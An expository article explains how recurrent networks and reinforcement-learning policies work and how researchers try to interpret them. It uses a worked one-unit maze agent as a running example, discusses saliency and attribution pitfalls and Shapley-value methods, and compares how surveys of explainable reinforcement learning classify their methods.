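# Explaining recurrent neural networks and reinforcement-learning policies

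## Recurrent networks, policies and kinds of explanation

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one step at a time. At each step it passes on a summary of what came before, called the hidden state. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, it receives a reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions. The two are often combined because an agent that can observe only part of its situation needs a memory, which an RNN can provide. Training produces millions or billions of numbers but no explanation of the system's outputs. Researchers in explainability, or interpretability, study those numbers or the system's behaviour to try to work out what it computes and why it produced a particular output.

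### Recurrent networks

A feed-forward network computes each output from the current input alone. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, call such networks static and contrast them with networks whose internal state evolves and influences later outputs. The recurrent form needs two functions:

```
h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)
y_t = G(h_t)
```

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state and y_t is the output. F has the same weights at every step. In the simplest version, h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b), where W_h and W_x are weight matrices, b is a constant and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

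A single unit is enough to show the mechanism. In this example, the unit has a recurrent weight of 0.8, an input weight of 1, no constant term and a starting state of 0, and it receives the sequence 1, 0, 1.

| Step | Input x_t | 0.8 h_{t-1} + x_t | Hidden state h_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.43 | 0.89 |

The sequence 0, 0, 1 would have ended at 0.76. Both sequences end with the same input, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.76 comes entirely from the input two steps earlier. But 0.89 is not enough to identify this history, because a single input of 1.43 on the first step would have produced the same state.

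The influence of old inputs also fades. A tiny increase in the third input raises the final state by about 0.20 times as much, but the same increase in the first input raises it by only 0.04 times as much, because each step in between multiplies the effect by 0.8 and by the slope of the tanh curve. Over long sequences, such products tend to vanish or explode. Training uses the same products to calculate how much each earlier computation contributed to a result, so a simple recurrent network has great difficulty learning long-range connections.

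The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, eases the problem by adding gates and a second store, the cell c_t. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes a gate as a unit whose value multiplies the value of another unit, so that the other unit's value passes through in full when the gate is one and is blocked when the gate is zero.

```
f_t = σ(W_f [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f)       forget gate
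i_t = σ(W_i [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_c [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c)    candidate content
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t         cell
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                   hidden state
```

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, σ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate sets how much new content is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell is passed to the hidden state. With a forget gate steady at 0.99, 37 per cent of a stored value remains after 100 steps, compared with less than 0.003 per cent at 0.9. The equations in *LSTM* (2015) describe a variant in which each gate also takes the cell as a direct input. Another variant, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), merges the cell and hidden state and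 has only two gates.

State-space models remove the squashing function from the loop. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update as follows, with s_t as the hidden state:

```
s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t
```

A_t determines what the state retains from the previous step, B_t what the new input adds to it, and C_t how the state contributes to the output. D_t passes the current input directly to the output. With A = 0.8 and B = 1, the sequence 1, 0, 1 gives the states 1, 0.8 and 1.64, and the last of these splits exactly into 0.64 from the first input and 1 from the third. The tanh network's state can't be split exactly in this way. In Mamba, the best-known family of state-space models, the coefficients depend on the input, so how much of an old input remains in the state depends on all the inputs that followed it.

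*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains that the three generations of Mamba differ mainly in A_t. Mamba-1 learns a fixed set of decay rates, and each input adjusts the step size over which they act. Mamba-2 applies one decay factor to a whole group of state entries, which shrinks that part of the state without rotating it. Mamba-3 adds a rotation that depends on the input, so the state can change direction as well as size.

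### Agents, policies and memory

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The Markov property holds when the current state and action fix those probabilities, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. Training aims at a high expected return,

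```
r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + ...
```

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. Two value functions summarise the future. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines V(s) as the return to expect from state s under the policy, and Q(s, a) as the return to expect after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on.

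Model-free training estimates these quantities, or adjusts the policy directly, from experience alone. Q-learning, for example, repeats one update after each step:

```
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a))
```

Here s' is the state that followed, α is a learning rate, and the maximum is over the next actions a'. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the reward plus the best value available from s'. The formula contains no transition probabilities, and the agent never receives a model of its environment. This leaves open whether the network forms something like one internally.

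In many tasks the agent's observation leaves out part of the state, which makes the model a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, give the example of Battleship, where an agent that learns only whether its last shot hit must keep track of where it has already fired. A single frame of an Atari game also leaves out part of the state, such as which way a ball is moving.

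A policy can handle incomplete observations by depending on history, which a recurrent network compresses into a state of fixed size. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026), the 2015 DRQN agent replaced the usual stack of recent frames with an LSTM that read one frame at a time. It matched the earlier DQN agent and performed better when observations were incomplete. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the standard interpretation, in which a recurrent agent's hidden state approximates a belief, meaning a probability for each possible true state given the agent's past observations and actions.

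The one-unit network from the table can serve as a policy for a small maze. At the start the agent receives a cue, +1 if the reward lies to the left and −1 if it lies to the right. It then receives 0 in the corridor and again at the junction, where it must turn. A memoryless policy can do no better than chance, because its input at the junction is 0 after either cue. In the recurrent network, the state h at the junction is 0.41 after a cue of +1 and −0.41 after a cue of −1. If the readout sets the probability of turning left to σ(5h), the agent turns the correct way 89 per cent of the time.

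If the correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns nothing, after a left cue, Q at the junction is 1 for left and 0 for right, and V under this policy is 0.89. With γ = 0.9, V at the start, two steps earlier, is 0.72.

If the corridor is lengthened so that nine zeros follow the cue, the state at the junction shrinks to 0.08 and the success rate falls to 60 per cent. If the recurrent weight is then raised from 0.8 to 1.5, the state settles near 0.86 or −0.86 and stays there however long the corridor is. Such a value, which the update leaves unchanged, is called a fixed point, and here it serves as the agent's memory of the cue.

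Agents do not always have to learn this kind of memory. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. The agents still recalled information over hundreds of steps and performed competitively on a wide range of tasks, though they did modestly worse on a few. A recurrent agent's good score also does not prove that its success is due to memory. On some simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with part of the information hidden outperformed memoryless agents that had all of it.

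### Where these systems stand in 2026

For several years, attention-based transformers displaced recurrent networks in language processing. An attention layer keeps a record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word), and that record grows with the text. A recurrent layer keeps a state of constant size, which saves memory but makes exact details from much earlier in the text hard to retrieve. Developers now combine the two kinds of layer.

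NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an 88-layer language model in which Mamba-2 blocks carry most of the information along the sequence, while a few attention layers connect distant tokens directly. NVIDIA built the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super from that model's weights (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies two other hybrid families: Qwen3.5, which has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Granite 4.0, which has four attention layers out of 40. According to *M²RNN* (2026), production models commonly use one attention layer in eight. Researchers are also still developing purely recurrent language models, and *Mamba-3* (2026) reports strong results for its design both alone and in hybrids.

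Reinforcement learning has spread just as widely. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using only wins and losses as reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Ataraxos, the Stratego program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), combines a network trained by self-play with search during play. In robotics, Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that the table-tennis robot Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026. A single policy network with about 4.5 million weights controls the robot during rallies.

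These policies need not be recurrent; the Generals.io agent, for example, is a transformer. Language models can be policies too. When developers train one by reinforcement learning, the text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer or from human preferences. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super, a partly recurrent network, with both kinds of reward, so it is also a policy.

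### Four distinctions between explanations

Explanations can cover one decision or the whole model. A local explanation of the maze agent might be that it turned left at this junction because the cue two steps earlier was +1. A global explanation of its policy might be that the agent turns to the side the cue indicated, but does so less reliably as the corridor gets longer. The local explanation is correct but does not reveal the failure in long corridors.

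A policy can be readable by design, or someone can explain it after training. "If the cue was +1, turn left" is a complete policy that anyone can check, and Saulières calls such explanations intrinsic. Post-hoc explanations start from a trained network. One common kind is a surrogate, a simpler model that researchers train to imitate the network. Its value depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the network does. Fidelity is not a concern with an intrinsic policy, because people read the same rule that chooses the actions. However, the policy may be too long to follow, or perform worse than the network it replaces.

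Methods also differ in whether they need access to a policy's internals or only its behaviour. Saulières separates model-specific methods, which suit one type of policy such as a recurrent network, from model-agnostic ones, which treat the agent as a black box. An investigator could discover the maze agent's trouble with long corridors from its behaviour alone, but finding the cause requires looking at the hidden state, which fades from 0.76 to 0.08.

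The last distinction is between correlation and intervention. The maze agent's hidden state at the junction tracks the cue perfectly, so a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activations, could read the cue from it, but that wouldn't show that the policy uses the information. The frozen networks that Wang and colleagues tested show that even random recurrent weights preserve much of the input history, whether or not anything downstream uses it. An intervention tests whether the policy uses the information. Overwriting 0.41 with −0.41 in the hidden state at the junction lowers the probability of turning left from 89 to 11 per cent.

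In large models the two kinds of evidence can conflict. Wang and Reid recovered unstated intermediate concepts from the recurrent states of Mamba models, such as "Seattle" in a question that mentions only the Space Needle. They then edited the activations to swap one concept for another. For example, if the intermediate concept in a question about a country's language was Brazil and the edit replaced it with Mexico, the correct new answer would be "Spanish". On questions of this type, the edited models often produced the substituted concept, here "Mexico", instead of the answer that follows from it.

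Different interventions can also lead to different conclusions about whether a component matters. Zeng and colleagues gave a Qwen3.5 model a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. One block of recurrent layers selects which entry the model looks up. When they inserted this block's output from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99 of 100 cases. Removing the block left the accuracy at 100 per cent, because later attention layers then recover the answer.

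## Why sequences need other methods than single inputs

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that researchers built most explanation tools for feed-forward networks, especially image classifiers. Some work unchanged on recurrent networks or agents. Others run but give misleading answers, and some questions about sequences and agents have no counterpart for a single image.

### Inside a recurrent network

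An early input can affect a later output only through all the states in between. The simplest case is a single linear unit with recurrent weight a:

```
h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t
```

Replacing h_{t-1} with its own formula, then h_{t-2} with its own, and so on back to a starting state of 0, gives:

```
h_t = x_t + a x_{t-1} + a² x_{t-2} + ... + a^k x_{t-k} + ...
∂h_t / ∂x_{t-k} = a^k
```

The last line is the gradient of the state with respect to an input k steps back, which is the rate at which the state changes as that input changes. If a is 0.9, the gradient is 1 for the current input and 0.9^50, or about 0.005, for an input 50 steps back. If a is 1.1, the gradient for the older input is about 117. In a network with many units, a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) replaces a at each step, and the gradient contains the product of these matrices.

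Many attribution methods score inputs by their gradients, so their scores can favour recent inputs even when the network relied on earlier ones. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs to sort synthetic sequences of 100 steps into two classes. The sequences were random noise except in one block of steps, where certain features were higher for one class and lower for the other. With the block between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of sequences correctly, so it must have used those steps. Yet its saliency map's overlap with the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is strict, as even the team's modified LSTM, which has direct access to earlier inputs, scored only 0.124. The bias also depends partly on training. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency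 Guided Training* (2021), a training procedure designed to produce more reliable saliency maps removed this bias towards late steps in an LSTM.

A small gradient does not show that an input went unused. El Hihi and Bengio explain in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* that to store a bit of information reliably, a recurrent network must keep its state near a stable value, where noise dies away. But near such a value, each step also shrinks the effect of small changes to earlier inputs, so the product of the derivatives soon approaches zero even though the information is still stored. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) also interprets vanishing gradients as a sign that the state is converging on a value it would reach from anywhere nearby.

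The one-unit maze agent shows how badly this can mislead. In the long corridor, where nine zeros follow a cue of +1, its two versions compare as follows.

| Recurrent weight | State at the junction | Correct turns | Gradient of the state with respect to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 60% | 0.025 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 99% | 0.00015 |

The agent that remembers the cue has a gradient about 170 times smaller than the agent that has nearly forgotten it. A small change to the cue barely affects the agent that remembers it, because its state still settles near 0.86. Changing the cue to −1 moves the state to −0.86 and reverses the turn.

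In state-space models, fading gradients can reflect real forgetting. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025), Wang, Cai and colleagues proved that an input's influence falls exponentially with distance if the state matrix is diagonal and all its diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the original Mamba. They trained models to classify small images presented as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4 to 12.6 per cent, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8 per cent. A transformer lost more from noise at the start than at the end, so the late pixels were not simply more informative. A saliency map that highlights late inputs would be roughly right about this Mamba model and wrong about the LSTM that Ismail's team tested. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the inputs and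 rerunning the network.

Gates raise a different problem because they multiply values instead of adding them. When an ordinary unit adds weighted inputs of 3 and 1 to get 4, the first input can be assigned three quarters of the credit and the second a quarter. But when a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the result is 2, and setting either the gate or the signal to zero lowers that result by 2. The two effects add up to 4, twice the result being explained.

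Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output's score back through a network as credit, keeping the total roughly constant. It needs an extra rule for LSTMs, because they multiply signals by gates. One rule gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that a gate only controls the flow of information. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* describes a game that breaks this assumption. The agent collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained an LSTM, simplified to have only input gates, to predict the final score from a record of the game. It learned to count coins and to use the moneybag to open the counter's input gate. The signal-only rule gave the moneybag no credit, while rules that gave the gate a share gave the moneybag some. On film reviews and simple arithmetic, however, the signal-only rule was among the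 best methods and the sharing rules did badly. The right split seems to depend on what a network has learned to do with its gates.

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, but their effect depends on the network's hidden state. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) trained networks to keep a running score in a toy language. After training, the equivalent of "good" added 1, "extremely good" added 2 and "not good" subtracted 1. The networks processed "good" with the same weights each time, but a preceding "extremely" or "not" had moved the hidden state to a region where "good" has a different effect.

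They then looked for such words in a network trained on Yelp reviews by measuring how much each of 10,000 common words changed the network's sensitivity to the next input. The search picked out "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "two" and "poisoning". Shuffling the words in the reviews, which breaks up phrases such as "not bad", lowered accuracy by only about 4 per cent, so most of this network's performance did not depend on word order. Even so, researchers cannot say what a unit in this network detects, as they often try to for image networks, without specifying the network's state.

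Sometimes the information that determines an output is present only in the state carried over from earlier steps. In one of El Hihi and Bengio's tasks, the first three inputs identify a class, the rest are noise, and the network must name the class at the end, when the current input contains no information about it. In an LSTM, even the hidden state h may be uninformative, because h is close to 0 whenever the output gate is, whatever the cell contains. A later input can open the gate and release the stored value. A probe on h could therefore miss what a probe on the cell would find. Researchers run a similar risk when they take tools that read a transformer's layer outputs and apply them to recurrent language models.

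### When actions change later inputs

An agent's action helps determine what the agent observes next, so the policy and its environment form a closed loop. An image classifier has no such loop, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. A single step can be explained by holding the observation fixed and asking why the policy chose its action, but explaining the loop also requires tracing how that action affects later observations and actions.

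Suppose an agent must take the correct turn at three junctions in a row, each with a sign, and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds. Without a sign, it guesses and is right half the time. Hiding the sign at any one junction lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.5, and hiding all three lowers it to 0.125. The three separate losses add up to 1.5, which is more than the full reward. If the agent could instead correct a wrong turn at the next junction, hiding one sign might barely reduce its expected reward, while hiding all of them might reduce it a great deal.

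Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define the two questions separately. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a result among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Here the contributors are the features of a state, and C is the set of features that the agent can still see:

```
local:   v(C) = expected return from s if the agent sees only C
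                whenever it is in s, and everything elsewhere
global:  v(C) = expected return from s if the agent sees only C
                in every state
```

In one small grid, the agent observes its x and y coordinates, and its best move is east from square 1 and north from every other square it visits. Square 2 is in the same row as square 1, so an agent in square 2 that sees only y is more likely to go east, which is wrong there. The local contribution of y in square 2 is therefore negative. Across the whole grid, y contributes 0.64 to the return and x contributes 1.43, so y helps overall even though it hurts in square 2.

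Hiding a feature also requires an assumption about what the agent would do without it. Beechey's team average the policy's behaviour over the states that match the features still visible, weighted by how often the agent visits them. These weights change whenever the policy does, whereas a classifier's weights come from a fixed dataset. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a learned estimator that can adapt to a changing policy, but estimating how often an agent visits each state remains difficult when the states are continuous.

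An action may be right only because of a reward that arrives much later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 ten steps away is worth 10 × 0.9^10, or about 3.49, now, so the agent should pass up an immediate reward of 1 if taking it would mean losing the later 10. With a discount factor of 0.7, the later reward is worth only about 0.28, and the agent should take the 1. A heat map of the current observation may show what the policy responded to, but it doesn't show the later reward that made the choice correct.

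The features that determine an agent's action may not affect the result. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), a vehicle follows a road sign to the right at a junction where the route to the left is equally short. The sign determines the turn but contributes nothing to the return, which is 8 either way. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, and hiding the sign's information lowers the expected return from 9 to 4. The framework therefore explains an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes separately.

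Reinforcement learning usually supplies no correct label for each step. A reward measures how well an action turned out but does not identify the best action, and there may be no single best one. Beechey and colleagues note that every first guess is equally good in a version of Mastermind with four possible codes. In the moneybag game, all the reward comes at the end, so it does not show which steps earned it. A researcher can easily separate the images a classifier got wrong from those it got right and compare the explanations. To do the same for an agent, the researcher must first work out which steps were mistakes, which requires estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Imitation learning, which trains a network to copy a demonstrator, does supply a label at each step, but that label is the demonstrator's action, which may not be the best one.

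### What unrolling settles

These differences are smaller than they may seem, because writing out a recurrent network's steps one after another turns it into a feed-forward network. For three steps:

```
h_3 = F(F(F(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)
```

Unrolled over three time steps, a recurrent layer becomes a network of three layers with shared weights and a new input at each layer. *Fundamentals of Recurrent Neural Network (RNN) and Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Network* (2018) explains that every recurrent network has a feed-forward equivalent that behaves identically for a finite number of steps. The usual training method relies on this equivalence, and explanation tools can too. LRP, for instance, applies to any network without cycles, including an unrolled LSTM. Some of the difficulties also arise without recurrence. Gradients can vanish in very deep feed-forward networks, and attention layers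 also multiply signals.

At any one step, a memoryless policy is an ordinary network that outputs action probabilities instead of class probabilities. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) observe in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers produce saliency maps for agents in much the same way as for image classifiers. Saulières likewise includes studies that explain agents with LIME and SHAP, two tools first used to explain classifiers.

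Ordinary tools can therefore answer questions about a fixed recording. They can show whether the maze agent would have turned right if the cue had been −1, whether its state at step 5 still contains the cue, or which part of a game frame most affects the probability of moving left.

Methods for single inputs leave open questions about what happens beyond the recorded steps. A network unrolled for ten steps describes only sequences of ten steps, so testing it cannot establish that the maze agent with a recurrent weight of 1.5 will remember the cue in a corridor of any length. The fixed points near 0.86 and −0.86 can establish this because they are properties of the update itself.

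A recording also doesn't contain what the agent would have observed after a different action. In principle, researchers could place a learned model of the environment between each action and the next observation, making the whole loop one deep network. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* lists the drawbacks of analysing such a loop with gradients, which include instability and exploding or vanishing gradients. Researchers can instead alter the environment and run the agent in it. Atrey and colleagues did part of this with Atari games by moving objects within the game itself, because editing the pixels of a frame leaves the underlying game unchanged.

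## How the surveys classify the methods

There are more than a dozen surveys of explainable reinforcement learning, and most of the major ones propose their own scheme for classifying the methods. The scheme affects how common each type of explanation appears to be. For example, explanations of whole policies look neglected in one survey but form the largest group in another, partly because the two surveys classify readable policies differently. These surveys cover recurrent networks only briefly, and most reviews of recurrent networks come from other fields.

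### Sorting by what a method explains

The broadest survey, by Saulières, appeared in October 2026. It covers more than 250 papers, none later than 2024, which Saulières found through twelve earlier surveys, their citations and a keyword search. Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain the agent's whole policy (a global explanation), a single action (a local explanation), or one sequence of interactions with the environment, which falls in between. For the maze agent, a sequence-level explanation might pick out the step at which a failed run went wrong.

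| Target | Works | How they explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | 176 | Readable policies (88), readable versions of the decision problem (49), summaries (29), visual analysis (10) |
| Single action | 90 | Importance of input features (54); most of the rest use expected outcomes |
| Sequence | 13 | Comparison with an alternative sequence (6), important steps, states or actions (4), readable versions of the decision problem (3) |

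Some works, such as the Shapley method of Beechey and colleagues, appear under more than one target. Of the 88 works on readable policies, 54 make the policy readable by design and 34 train a surrogate. Hierarchical policies, which split a task into subtasks, are the largest group among the 54, with 20 works, followed by rules with 12 and decision trees with 10. Decision trees are the largest group among the surrogates, with 17. The figure of 54 overstates the interest in explanation because, according to Saulières, eight of the hierarchical works do not focus on interpretability and four of the tree works do not aim at it.

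Saulières attributes the low count for sequences to the influence of research on classifiers, where methods explain either one decision or the whole model. That seems plausible, but the count also depends on how the survey sorts the works. Another 13 works show people selected stretches of an agent's behaviour, and Saulières puts them under policies because the stretches are meant to summarise the whole policy. So researchers use sequences as explanations fairly often, but much less often try to explain why a particular episode went as it did.

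### Other ways to divide the field

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by whether their explanations are local or global and whether they are intrinsic or post-hoc, a scheme borrowed from work on classifiers. Of the 15 methods in their table, 12 are post-hoc, and they conclude that most methods imitate a complex model instead of building a simple one. Saulières's figures of 54 and 34 support the opposite conclusion, but the comparison is inexact, because post-hoc methods include much more than surrogates and Saulières includes works that were never intended to explain. The scheme's weakness is that its categories don't refer to rewards, time or the environment.

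*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of a survey published in 2024, classifies methods by what they explain about the agent. Feature-importance methods identify what in the current state affected an action. Methods in a second category identify the training experiences, or the parts of the decision problem, that led to the agent's behaviour. Policy-level methods describe the agent's long-term behaviour. The preprint is narrower in scope than Saulières's survey. It covers only published work on single agents whose developers named explainability or interpretability as a goal, and it samples 49 of 92 candidate papers.

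Milani's team call policy-level explanation "less-studied", and their table lists 24 works under feature importance and only 9 at policy level. Yet policies are by far the largest group in Saulières's survey. Much of the difference between the surveys arises because Milani's team put readable policies under feature importance, on the grounds that such a policy shows which features lead to each action. Moving the nine works on readable policies to policy level would leave 15 works under feature importance and 18 at policy level.

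Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that these categories overlap. A policy written as a program, for instance, shows which features matter and also describes long-term behaviour. They instead group methods by parts of the learning process: the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. They place each method in one category according to its main aim, which avoids double entries but requires judging what that aim is. They also cover methods that bring human knowledge into training, which they say earlier surveys largely ignored.

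*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) treats interpretability as a property of a model and explainability as something people do to a model after training. It concentrates on interpretability, which it divides into readable inputs, readable models of transitions and rewards, and readable decision-making. This focus suits the survey's aim of letting people inspect a policy before using it in areas such as driving or medicine, but it is less helpful to someone who already has an opaque network and needs to understand it.

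Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods into four levels. Feature-level methods find the important parts of an observation, state-level methods find the important steps in a run, dataset-level methods find the influential training data, and model-level methods make the policy itself readable. Saulières has no main category for training data and puts the few works that trace behaviour back to training experience among the policy summaries.

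Cheng and colleagues count language models as agents, which makes the dataset level more important. Influence functions, one technique at this level, estimate how a model would change if a training example had more weight or were missing. Cheng and colleagues report that influence functions perform poorly on large language models. One possible reason is that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily change its behavior.

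*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, by Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), the preprint of a survey published in 2023, proposes the most ambitious scheme, based on how people explain behaviour. At the lowest level, an explanation describes an agent's immediate reaction to its input. Higher levels add the agent's goal, its predictions of what others intend, and its beliefs about what others expect of it. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz argue that most work in explainable AI stays at the lowest level. They think reinforcement learning could go further because each state follows from an earlier action, so a chain of transitions can support a causal explanation. Qing's team find the framework clear and rigorous but note that existing methods cover only a much simpler version of it. The scheme is probably more useful for identifying methods that nobody has built yet than for classifying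 existing ones.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2024) covers ten earlier reviews and 189 studies, and links the methods to questions people might have, such as how to get an agent to do a particular thing. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) covers planning and robotics as well as reinforcement learning. It distinguishes explanations of the decision sequence, of the algorithm that produced it, and of the environment.

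The overview's main criticism is that these fields rarely borrow from one another. For example, planning researchers have developed explanations that correct a user's misunderstanding of the task, but very little work has applied them to reinforcement learning. Conversely, reinforcement learning has many techniques for conveying a long policy, while planning has few, even though a plan can have thousands of steps. The overview is short, gives no counts, and calls for a unified taxonomy but does not provide one.

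### One method in four schemes

Decision-tree extraction trains a tree of yes-or-no tests to copy a network's choice of actions. Its place differs from survey to survey.

| Survey | Place in the scheme | What the placement brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Saulières | Whole policy, readable, surrogate | The tree is a separate model that imitates the network |
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance, conversion of an existing policy | A reader can trace each action to tests on features |
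| Puiutta and Veith | Post-hoc, both global and local | A reader can study the whole tree or follow one path through it |
| Cheng and colleagues | Model level | The result is a policy that people can read |

Puiutta and Veith classify soft decision trees, which replace hard yes-or-no tests with graded ones, as both local and global. This fits the way people use trees, but it also shows that the two categories do not separate methods cleanly.

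The model level has a more serious drawback, since it groups different kinds of methods together. Cheng and colleagues cite two tree methods as examples, but Saulières lists one as readable by design and the other as a surrogate. Fidelity is a concern only for the surrogate. Milani's team point out that people who study a surrogate are reading an approximation, not the original policy.

None of the four placements shows whether the original policy has memory. A tree that tests only the current observation could not copy the maze agent, because it would also need the earlier inputs or the hidden state as features.

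### Why there is no standard, and what the field lacks

Many methods can be used to answer more than one question, so anyone who puts each method in a single category has to decide which question comes first. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL) trains a network and then searches for a short program that behaves like it. Puiutta and Veith classify it as intrinsic, while Saulières lists it as a surrogate. Both classifications are defensible because the program can serve either as a readable policy that controls the agent or as a copy of the network that controls it.

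EDGE predicts an episode's final reward and marks the steps that mattered most. Three surveys classify it differently. Milani's team group it with methods that break down the reward, Cheng's team put it at the state level, and Saulières counts it among explanations of sequences.

The basic terms also lack agreed definitions. Puiutta and Veith found one definition of interpretability as the ability to present something in terms a person can understand, and another that requires users to be able to predict a method's result. A readable rule that is too long to work through could meet only the first. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" only for a property of the model, whereas Saulières uses "explanation" for both readable policies and post-hoc accounts. Qing and colleagues conclude that the field has no standard criteria for defining or evaluating explainability.

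The surveys also serve different purposes. Saulières's scheme makes it quick to find a method that explains a single action, while Cheng's is better for finding methods that identify which training data caused a behaviour. A single standard would lose some of this usefulness, which may be why researchers writing each new survey find good reasons to reject the last one's categories.

The surveys agree more about what the field lacks. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method in the field. User studies also appear in 55 of the 238 (23 per cent). Milani's team found them in 12 of the 49 papers in its 2022 sample (24 per cent). The samples differ, but they give no sign that user studies have become more common. Puiutta and Veith complained in 2020 that researchers neglected the human side and made little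 use of psychology or philosophy.

Milani's team proposes two kinds of benchmark. One would compare explanations of the same type, such as decision trees, partly in environments simple enough for a tree to represent the best policy, so that researchers know what a good method should find. The other would compare explanations of any type on a set task. Cheng and colleagues describe a common test of fidelity that needs no human subjects. Researchers remove the features, steps or data that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops, then remove the unimportant ones and check whether performance stays nearly the same.

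Milani's team also warn against explanations that sound plausible but have no basis in how the agent decides, because they can increase trust without justifying it. They want more methods that use rewards, causal models of the environment and long-term behaviour. This is consistent with Saulières's counts four years later, which show a shortage of sequence-level work. Saulières adds that people need practical interfaces to use the methods.

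### Where recurrent networks appear

Two of the surrogate works in Saulières's survey turn a recurrent policy into a Moore machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state. Milani's team have a category for converting recurrent networks, with three works, one of which does not rely on a recurrent policy. Elsewhere in Saulières's survey, a recurrent network helps produce explanations by generating candidate equations that can serve as readable policies. The three works that visualise an agent's internal representations all study DQN agents, which carry no hidden state.

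These schemes therefore have no obvious category for the finding that the maze agent stores its cue in fixed points. The closest fit would be a two-state machine extracted from the network, which would represent the agent's two memories but not how the update maintains them.

*Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2005) reviews methods dating back to the early 1990s, most of which extract finite-state machines. Its taxonomy breaks the methods into common operations: dividing the network's continuous state space into regions, running the network to see which regions it visits, building rules from the transitions, and simplifying the rules. The review describes these methods in far more detail than the reinforcement-learning surveys do, but it predates deep reinforcement learning.

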